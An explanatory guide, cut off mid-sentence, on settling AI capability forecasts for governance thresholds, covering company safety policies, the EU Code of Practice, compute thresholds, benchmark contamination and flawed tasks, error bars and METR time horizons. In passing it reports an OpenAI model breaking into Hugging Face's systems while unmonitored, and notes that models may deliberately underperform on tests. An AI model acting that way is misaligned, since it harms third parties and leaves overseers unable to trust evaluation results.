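# How to verify and report uncertainty in AI capability forecasts used for governance thresholds

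## Where AI rules depend on capability forecasts

A capability forecast is a dated statement about what AI systems will be able to do, preferably with a probability attached, such as "There is a 50% chance that by the end of next year some model can break into a well-defended company network without human help." For most of the field's history, little depended on whether such forecasts were right, but some laws, codes and company safety policies now attach duties to them. These rules use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards, make a decision or stop work. Nobody knows in advance when a model will first reach a given threshold (its threshold date), and much of the preparation has to happen before then.

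Most of these thresholds come from frontier safety policies, in which companies developing the most advanced AI state which abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, such policies later served as a foundation for legislation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

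### Measuring a model and forecasting the next one

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of marking, such as a few hundred programming problems with automatic tests for the answers. A capability evaluation examines more broadly whether a model can do a particular thing, usually something dangerous, and uses benchmark scores as only part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates automated tests from "deep dives", such as probing by human experts or laboratory studies. For the automated tests, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. One threshold concerns whether a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Nobody can safely test this from end to end, so OpenAI uses questions on each of five stages, from the first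 idea to the release of an agent.

Test results depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into prompts, tools, computing budget and extra training to bring out a model's full ability. Elicitation techniques keep improving, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound. Measurements of existing models are therefore uncertain, but a tester who doubts a result can test the model again with better tools. A forecaster has to judge, for a model that does not exist yet, how much computing power will go into it, what its developers will have learned by then, and how both will affect the ability in question. More testing today can inform that judgement but cannot settle it.

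Rules need forecasts as well as measurements because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a set of safeguards takes six months to put in place and a company tests its newest models every three months. In the worst case, a model crosses the capability threshold the day after a test. The company finds out three months later and finishes the safeguards six months after that, so the capability has existed for nine months without them. To have the safeguards ready by the date the model crossed the threshold, the company would have had to start six months earlier on the basis of a forecast, because its tests were still negative.

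Delaying a model's release until its safeguards are ready can work when the danger begins with release. OpenAI's lower threshold, High, largely follows this approach, since most of the safeguards against misuse have to be in place before deployment. Its upper threshold, Critical, also requires safeguards during development, because a model that can attack hardened computer systems on its own is dangerous even inside the laboratory. Holding back one developer's model also doesn't help a government or software vendor that has to prepare for models released by others.

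On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had spent a few days testing Astra, an unreleased model, and had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems and that the largest planned training run was on hold. Part of the slowdown was due to a separate incident in which another OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, as it reported in *Path to Astra*.

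In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached a Critical level. It gave no date or probability, and it announced the revision only after finding that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. OpenAI did better on biology. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, it described the safeguards it was already building.

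Developers can also leave a safeguard off because they misjudge a model's abilities, even if nobody calls that judgment a forecast. The model that broke into Hugging Face was running without the monitoring that might have caught it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

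### The European Code of Practice

The most explicit demand for a forecast is in Europe. The AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the EU market. These providers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its longest-range provisions are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories write a safety framework, define tiers for each major risk, and notify the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

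For each risk for which a signatory has defined tiers, Measure 1.1(2)(c) requires the framework to contain "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier that any of their existing models has reached. The estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", and may draw on forecasts and surveys produced with other providers. They "will be supported by justifications, including underlying assumptions and uncertainties".

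Because of the difference between "may" and "will", providers must give reasons and some account of the uncertainty, but they need not give a range. A provider that writes "the second quarter of 2027" with the required explanation complies as fully as one that supplies a probability distribution. The phrase "reasonably foresee" is not tied to a probability either. A provider that privately puts the chance of reaching the next tier at 10% by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027 and 90% by the end of 2030 could defend any of those years. Two companies with identical beliefs could therefore send the AI Office dates four years apart, and an official comparing them would wrongly conclude that the companies disagree.

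The Code also has no test of whether the estimates turn out right. Signatories must keep the framework up to date and log each change with a version number, a date and a reason, so somebody could later score successive estimates. However, in a recital (an introductory clause that guides interpretation), the signatories recognise that information about future developments will be "understood as subject to change". This is sensible protection for a company giving an honest estimate, but it also covers careless estimates.

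The public may never see the estimates. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), released on 28 May, is the public summary of the company's framework under the Code. It describes three tiers of ability for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model, but gives no timeline for reaching any of them. The public therefore cannot check any dates OpenAI may have given the AI Office.

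The Code also relies on forecasts, less obviously, in the timing of tests. Signatories must run lighter tests throughout a model's life at "trigger points", which they may define by measures such as elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or wider user access. Choosing how far apart to space these tests requires an assumption about how much the model's capabilities can rise between them. Testing every three months, for example, is safe if capabilities cannot rise significantly in that time.

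### What the companies ask of themselves

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Most of its thresholds describe what AI systems can do, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. The threshold for automated research and development also covers the rate of AI progress. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company comes to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of AI progress that plausibly owes a lot to automation. Because of the words "or expect", a forecast can trigger the threshold even if no qualifying model exists.

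In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had judged the threshold met, based on what it expects from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the passage and adds that the company did not specify the models, the size of the acceleration or the date. The evaluation organisation METR had already found it plausible that the models of July 2026 had crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

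Anthropic has also made promises that depend on forecasts about its rivals. If it has developed "or will imminently develop" a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic does not define "imminently" or "soon" in months, so a company that expects a competitor to catch up within half a year may conclude that the promise does not apply.

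Earlier versions of the policy were more numerical. The 2023 version called for tests showing that a model was far enough below a dangerous threshold to leave a buffer for a sixfold scale-up, which required testers to predict what a larger model would do. Anthropic (2026) explained the change in its log entry for October 2024, conceding that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer and that it could not predict the buffer confidently with its techniques. It had relied on observation and "rough predictions", and thought that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The replacement text called only for informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model's abilities. Under the present policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with separate analyses in between for certain much more capable models, but it does not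 have to publish a probability that a model will reach a threshold by a given date.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* relies on forecasts at several points but does not explain how to make them. If "our forecasts and threat models" suggest that a model could pose a severe risk while still in development, the company will test it at a chosen checkpoint during training. It will start work on safeguards once a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold, before any formal finding. Models that have reached "or are forecasted to reach" Critical capability need extra protection during development. The framework does not define "likely", specify a forecasting horizon, or make anyone responsible for comparing past forecasts with what happened.

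OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves AI has two forms. The "leading indicator" is an AI research scientist of superhuman ability. The "lagging indicator" is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company that waited to measure the lagging indicator would not know it had crossed the threshold until several months later.

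OpenAI ties its tests to deployments rather than a fixed schedule. It runs its automated suite on every frontier model it plans to release, and on major new agents that only its own staff use, before deploying them. Under the EU rules, it also decides every six months whether the safety reports for its most capable models need an update. It can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, so the exception relies on a small forecast. OpenAI has said that it will revise the *Preparedness Framework*, so these terms may change.

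Google DeepMind comes closest to building the testing interval into the threshold. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework describe "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, a score low enough to signal that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. Setting that score well requires knowing how fast scores rise and when the next round will be. The first version, from 2024, aimed for a new round for every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) and for every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

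### Training compute as a hidden forecast

Some laws set thresholds by the amount of computation used to train a model, without referring to forecasts. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers of frontier models must make certain safety disclosures to the public, and the largest developers must also publish a safety framework.

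Both numbers are proxies for capability. When lawmakers set them, they predicted that models above the threshold would have abilities that deserve attention and models below it would not. Such a forecast can be wrong in both directions at once. Suppose, using figures from Anthropic's policy, that each year developers use three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient. If a leading model used 10^25 FLOP when lawmakers set that threshold, then three years later leading models would use 27 times as much, about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and the threshold would cover many models far behind them. Meanwhile, the ability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take a twenty-seventh of that, about 3.7 × 10^23, so a model with the ability that worried lawmakers could fall far below the threshold.

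In July 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice warned that the compute threshold could soon cover too many models. They had assumed that 5 to 15 providers would carry the systemic-risk duties, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise or supplement the threshold and to give providers a quick way to contest the presumption of systemic risk. Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to capability, because some methods draw more ability out of a model without a matching increase in training. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning were already improving models in this way.

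There are still good reasons to use compute thresholds. Officials can check them against records, and developers know whether the rules apply to them before a dangerous model exists. The thresholds decide only who must examine their models, so setting one too low creates unnecessary paperwork for some companies, which is better than setting it so high that nobody has to examine a dangerous model. Lawmakers have also allowed for corrections. The Commission can amend the European threshold, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to reconsider the law's definitions every year from 2027. Both thresholds were still shaping company practice in mid-2026, when OpenAI described its *Frontier Governance Framework* as dependent on legal compute thresholds.

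The table sets out what each document leaves someone to predict. None of them sets a standard of accuracy for the prediction.

| Document | What someone has to forecast | Standard of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 1.1(2)(c) (European Commission) | When the provider will have a model above the highest risk tier it has reached | None. Reasons, assumptions and uncertainties are compulsory; ranges and probabilities are optional |
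| *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (Anthropic) | Whether AI progress will double in speed; whether the company or a competitor will soon have a highly capable model | None |
| *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (OpenAI) | Whether a model is likely to cross a threshold, or could pose a severe risk during development | None |
| *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI) | No threshold dates in the public text | None |
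| Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 versions (Google DeepMind) | Whether a model could reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests | None |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | Implicitly, that training compute will keep picking out the most capable models | None. The Commission can amend the number |
| California SB 53, 10^26 operations | Implicitly, the same | None. Yearly review of the definitions from 2027 |

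## Fixing the target and checking the benchmark data

Judging a forecast's accuracy requires a settlement rule, which is fixed in advance and determines whether the forecast came true. For a capability forecast, the rule must specify the event, the date, the test version, the elicitation effort, the source that will be used to decide the outcome, and what happens if that source becomes unavailable.

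AI scores depend even on the later items, which may look fussy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a guide to testing models, describes how a cap on response length can cut a model off before it reaches its answer, and how two methods of extracting the final answer can score the same text differently. A forecast that some model will score 80% by June could therefore come true under one laboratory's procedure and fail under another's, even if both test the same model.

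The claim that models will soon help novices build weapons resembles the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds for biological weapons. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes a trial that comes close to testing this claim. Novices attempt a simulation of the core steps, with or without a model, and the testers compare their success rates. The table turns such a trial into a question that could be settled, using numbers that are only illustrative.

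| Part of the rule | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | In a randomised trial, novices with an AI model complete a harmless stand-in for a weapons procedure at least 20 percentage points more often than novices with internet search alone. Each group has at least 100 people, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero |
| Date | The report appears by 31 December 2027 |
| Deciding source | The first qualifying report from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body |
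| Test version | The procedure and marking scheme that the institute registers before it recruits anyone |
| Elicitation effort | A version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, with web search, no usage limit and a day's training for participants |
| If the source disappears | The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation decides on the same terms. If neither body publishes a qualifying trial in time, the question is void |

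The rule needs a minimum group size because small trials give imprecise estimates. If 10 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 30 of 100 succeed with it, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 31. If 2 of 20 succeed without it and 6 of 20 with it, the difference is the same, but the interval runs from about −4 to 44, so the model may have made no difference. The question is void if nobody runs the trial, because otherwise a forecaster could score well by predicting that the institute would lack the money to run it.

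The rewritten question leaves out much of the original threshold. A harmless exercise doesn't test obtaining the materials, avoiding the police or delivering the weapon, and volunteers are not determined attackers. The 20-point margin also excludes small increases that could be very dangerous. If a model raised the success rate from 1% to 5%, five times as many attackers would succeed, but the question would still settle as "no". The forecast also covers only cases where an institute runs such a trial and is willing to publish an alarming result. A forecaster should therefore give two numbers: the probability that the question settles as "yes", and the probability that a model really has reached the capability threshold, given a "yes".

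### Leaked answers

Most forecasts extrapolate from past scores, which can be wrong even if the target is clear. One old problem is leakage, in which information from a model's test data gets into the process of building it, making the model look better than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, surveyed fields that had adopted machine learning and found leakage in 17 of them, affecting 294 papers. They also reran civil war prediction studies in which complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better.

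Language models have their own version of the problem, called contamination, in which the text a model learned from includes the test questions or answers. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and change requests from open-source software projects. The model writes a fix, and the project's automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and developers soon reported scores on it for every major model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the set eighteen months after releasing it.

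OpenAI tested for contamination by giving GPT-5 each task with its official solution and having it question three other models for up to 15 turns. Another model judged how much they revealed about the task that they could only have known from training. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number. This shows that the models had seen some of the test in training, but OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks they had memorized or how many points this added to their scores.

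A 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, cited in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), gives some idea of the size of the effect. On two earlier coding tests, it found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most similar to their training data and on those least similar to it. Some of that gap may be legitimate, since anyone does better on familiar kinds of problem. But contamination is a particular problem for forecasting because it can grow over time. Each new model is trained on more recent internet data, which contains more discussion of the test, so scores can rise faster than ability.

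### Broken questions and false ceilings

OpenAI also examined whether the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were fair. It had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task, for example, failed any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name the instructions didn't give. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions hadn't mentioned.

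Because OpenAI chose tasks that a model had struggled with, the 59.4% does not apply to the whole test. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. A model that failed all of those and passed everything else would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left little room for improvement without memorized answers. Models that had memorized answers could score above 84%, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

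A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near its ceiling that it can no longer separate good models from better ones. Forecasters who mistake saturation for a slowdown in AI will predict threshold dates that are too late. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked for saturation by measuring the gap between the best model and the median model on a normalised scale. They dropped four of their 56 benchmarks because the gap was below 0.05. This check works for comparing a broad range of models, but someone forecasting the best model's performance should also estimate the highest score that a sound solver could get.

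OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement lasted less than five months. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. In a parallel review with five engineers per task, human engineers judged 249 to be broken.

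If models failed every broken task, no score could exceed 73% by the agents' count of broken tasks or 66% by the engineers' count. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them, partly because some tests accepted incomplete fixes. The faults can therefore raise or lower the score, and the total alone is not enough to tell whether it is too high or too low.

A forecaster who extended the SWE-bench Verified trend in early 2026 would have predicted very slow progress in programming, while one who drew a straight line through the SWE-Bench Pro scores would have predicted a perfect score about three months after the last of them. Neither could correct the scores later because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone could have recalculated every model's score using only the sound tasks.

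### Whether the test measures the ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can have perfect questions and still lack it. Desai and colleagues tested for it by running 53 models on their 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. If reasoning tests measure reasoning, a model's rank on one should predict its rank on another reasoning test better than it predicts the model's rank on a knowledge test. Often it did not, and rankings on reasoning tests agreed with rankings on knowledge tests about as closely as rankings within either group agreed with each other.

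A shared format (multiple choice, for example, or free answers marked by an AI) predicted agreement between two benchmarks more strongly than a shared subject did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 in a regression on both. One popular test of social bias agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. In one question, a model must say which of two people is strong when told only that both go to the gym. It may get this wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

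So a rising score on a biology test may largely reflect general improvement in models, which is weak evidence about whether a model has reached a threshold for a particular weapons skill. The study covers only tests with a single question and answer, but the company thresholds for cyberattacks and automated research concern long, multi-step tasks. Desai and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not remove the influence of general ability, which could make distinct skills look alike.

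Many test developers have not gathered this kind of evidence. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so newer tests may be better.

### How long the model gets to work

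Many current models do better when they are allowed to work on a problem for longer. Testers limit this by setting a budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute measured how much this budget affects performance. They tested six models on five benchmarks, giving each model five attempts at each task with feedback on whether its submitted answer was right and five without. They also drew on earlier cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

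| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
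| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains in mathematics and expert knowledge varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems, so the 11.7-point gain is about one and a half problems. The scoring was also generous, because a model got credit if any of its submissions was right, even if it later submitted a different answer. A real user often cannot tell which of several answers to trust. But on 71 cybersecurity exercises, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even that very large budget did not show the most they could do.

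McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while later ones mostly kept improving. A series that holds the budget at a low level will therefore understate the newest models most, making progress look slower than it is. If testers raise the budget over time, the series will mix progress in the models with the effect of larger budgets. The best data give each model's score at several budgets, so a forecaster can compare models at the same budget and see whether each model's score has levelled off.

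A model may also deliberately underperform on a test, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "sandbagging", so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

### How much of a score is noise

Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) notes that evaluations are increasingly used to decide whether a model meets a required standard, and argues that this use requires a measure of uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), which introduces free software for calculating uncertainty, warns that the same model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two different models.

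Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the basic formula. Suppose a test has n questions, each marked right or wrong, and a model answers a share p of them correctly. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set that the testers could have used. The standard error is the typical distance between the model's score on this sample and its score on the larger set:

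SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × SE.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but many tests ask them in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong, so they provide less information than the same number of separate questions. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − p)(sⱼ − p))

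Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the marks (1 or 0) on two different questions in the same group, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. If a model tends to pass or fail related questions together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. When every group has m questions and the correlation between marks in a group is r, the formula simplifies to SE × √(1 + (m − 1)r).

Suppose a company begins work on safeguards when a model's score suggests that it may have reached 65% on a test. The test has 400 questions in 100 groups of four, and the model scores 60%.

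- If the questions are independent, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or 2.4 points. The 95% interval is 55.2% to 64.8%, and the company concludes that the model is below 65%.
- If the correlation within groups is 0.5, the standard error is 2.4 × √2.5, or 3.9 points. The interval is 52.4% to 67.6%, and the company can no longer rule out 65%.

Differences at least this large occur in real tests. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34, so the test had in effect only about 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which asks the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. Because the correction varies this much,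 it has to be calculated for each test.

Testers can reduce the error by asking each question several times and averaging the marks, but this removes only the noise from the model's inconsistency. When comparing two models, they should also account for both having answered the same questions. If each score has a standard error of 2.4 points and the models' marks have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 2.4 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give 3.5.

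The right error bar also depends on the settlement rule. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3), a report from the US standards institute that uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on all similar questions. If a forecast concerns whether a model will pass 80% on a named test, the questions are fixed and the only noise comes from the model giving different answers on different runs, so Miller's formula would give too wide an interval. If the forecast concerns the underlying ability, the choice of questions adds uncertainty and the formula is valid. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*,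 NIST's summary of the study.

An error bar doesn't correct for a developer choosing which result to publish. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta, Google and Amazon were among a few companies that could test several versions privately and publish only the final score. In a simulation, trying ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points, enough to predict that a model would win 64% of comparisons against an equally good one. The researchers then submitted several versions to the real site and found that a company could raise its published score even if the versions were identical. If companies try more versions each year, published scores will rise faster than the models improve.

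### What Costa's audit found

Even when individual scores are sound, they must be comparable before anyone can draw a trend through them. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but audited the public data instead, because the data could not support the forecast without strong extra assumptions. The audit covers evidence up to 12 August 2026 and includes 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as releases, results and corrections.

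Many forecasts rely on the assumption that ability grows with training compute, so they require data on both for the same systems. Of the 62 systems, 35 were open-weight (anyone could download them) and 27 were closed. Costa found compute estimates for all the open systems but only eight of the closed ones, and for none of the closed systems released in 2026. The measure of ability was METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. It was available for 26 systems, all closed. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon.

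There are only seven data points, and they are unrepresentative because companies choose what to disclose and have become more secretive. Filling in the missing figures as if they were missing at random would carry that bias into the forecast. A forecaster can avoid the problem by plotting time horizons against release dates instead, which Costa accepts can be useful, but the forecast then can't account for a sudden change in how fast compute grows.

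Costa also compared results for the seven systems tested on both version 1.0 of METR's time-horizon test and its replacement, version 1.1. Costa put the horizons on a logarithmic scale, on which each step is a doubling, and fitted a straight line from old results to new ones. A slope of 1 would mean that growth rates stayed the same, even if the new version made every horizon longer or shorter by the same factor. The slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling on the old test corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one.

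If somebody plots results from the old test for early models and from the new test for later ones, the line will become about a fifth steeper where the two sets meet, even if the models improve at a constant pace. A doubling time of six months on the old test becomes five months on the new one, or between 4.3 and 5.9 months given the interval. If a capability threshold is five doublings away on the new scale, it is 30 months away at the old rate and 25 months away at the converted rate, with a range of 22 to 29. A company that needs six months to build its safeguards could lose most of that time by using the old rate.

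The slope is uncertain. Leaving out any one system gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single system explains the result. But with seven systems, a real difference of this size would be detected only about 63% of the time, and studies with such low power tend to exaggerate the effects they find. Under the same conditions, detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 systems. Costa's method also treats the old scores as exact, and random errors in those scores would usually make the fitted slope too low.

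The result of a second comparison depended on the scale used. Six systems had scores on both MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.312 with plain percentages and 0.976 with log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The log-odds slope suggests that growth rates carry over almost unchanged. Log-odds are the more natural choice because percentages cannot exceed 100, but other scales are also reasonable. A forecaster who joins the two tests should say which scale they used and try at least one other.

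The safest remedy is to test the old models again on the new version. The 26 time horizons in Costa's record all come from version 1.1, so a forecaster who uses only those doesn't need to join results from different versions. However, this means relying entirely on METR. Of the 71 substantive measurements in the record, 52 (73.2%) came from that one METR programme. That total matches two horizons for each of 26 systems, one at 50% success and one at 80%, so the number of separately tested systems is presumably closer to 26.

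Costa measured the concentration by squaring each source's share of the measurements and adding the results, which gave 0.542. The data include 16 sources, but 1.85 equally large sources would give the same figure. Only six of the 71 measurements came from peer-reviewed publications. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative, all of its results may be wrong in the same direction, and adding more of them will not reveal the error. Costa doesn't fault METR for the concentration, and notes that its careful documentation made the audit possible. The problem is that nobody else has run a comparable series for as long.

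Costa's percentages describe only the 62 systems in the audit. Costa selected them partly because they had the records needed for the original forecast, and lists four known systems that the sample leaves out. A different selection could change both the seven and the 73%. The comparisons between versions use very few systems, and MMLU-Pro differs from MMLU in its questions and number of answer options, so the two may not measure the same thing. The audit also covers only public evidence. Companies know how much compute they used and have unpublished test results, so they may be able to make forecasts that outsiders can't. Costa also reviewed 56 further sources, covering 16 kinds of measurement from energy use to field experiments, and concluded that none could serve as a single replacement.

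### Accepting or rejecting a data series

Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard come with an audit trail, including the results of manual checks, any requirements the tests leave unstated, the precautions against leakage and a second score on the cleaner questions. Few public series would meet that standard today. A flawed series may still be useful as a lower bound or with a wider prediction interval, so the list separates faults a forecaster can repair from those that should rule a series out.

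1. Compare the test with the event in the settlement rule. Reject the series if the only connection is a shared label, such as "biology".
2. Look for an independent check of the questions. If there are verdicts on each question, recalculate the scores on the sound ones. Reject the series if there are none and the suspected share of broken questions is larger than the rise you are extrapolating.
3. Find out whether the models could have seen the answers. Prefer private questions, or ones written after the models' training ended. Reject the series if models can recite the solutions and nobody has scored a clean subset.
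4. Estimate the highest score that a sound solver could get. Once the best models are within a few points of it, stop using the series to measure speed.
5. Check that every model had the same token budget, tools and number of attempts. If scores were still rising at the limit, treat them as lower bounds.
6. Ask for the number of questions, the number of groups and the clustered standard error. If you have the marks for each question, calculate the error yourself. Without either, widen the interval.
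7. Find out who chose which results to publish. Leave out scores that a developer selected from several private attempts.
8. Keep different versions of a test apart unless the same models have taken both. With only a handful of shared models, carry the uncertainty in the slope into the forecast.
9. Count the independent testing programmes, not the data points. With only one, add uncertainty for errors that all its results may share.

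## Building a range for the threshold date

Once the target and the data are sound, a forecaster can estimate when a model will cross the threshold. METR's time horizon series is a good example because METR publishes its data and code, and several outsiders have reanalysed them. None of the policies described above sets its threshold in hours, so this example assumes that a model crosses the threshold when its 50% time horizon reaches 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

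### From test runs to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which comes down to five steps.

1. Time people on each task. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (This averages the logarithms, so one very slow person affects it less than an ordinary average.)
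2. Run the model six times on each task. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail, and staff look for runs in which the model cheated.
3. Fit a success curve, log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t. Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer.
4. Find the length at which the curve passes through 50%. The left side of the equation is zero there, so the time horizon is H = 2^(α/β).
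5. Plot log₂ H for the leading models against their release dates and fit a straight line, log₂ H = a + b × date. If dates are in months, the doubling time is D = 1/b months.

Suppose the fit gives α = 5.34 and β = 0.6. The model's 50% horizon is then 2^8.9 minutes, or about 8 hours. The same curve gives it an 86% chance of success on a one-hour task and 23% on a 32-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only about 97 minutes, so forecasters have to state which success rate they are using.

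An 8-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 8 hours. Models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would be quicker.

### From a time horizon to a date

If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the time left before the threshold is

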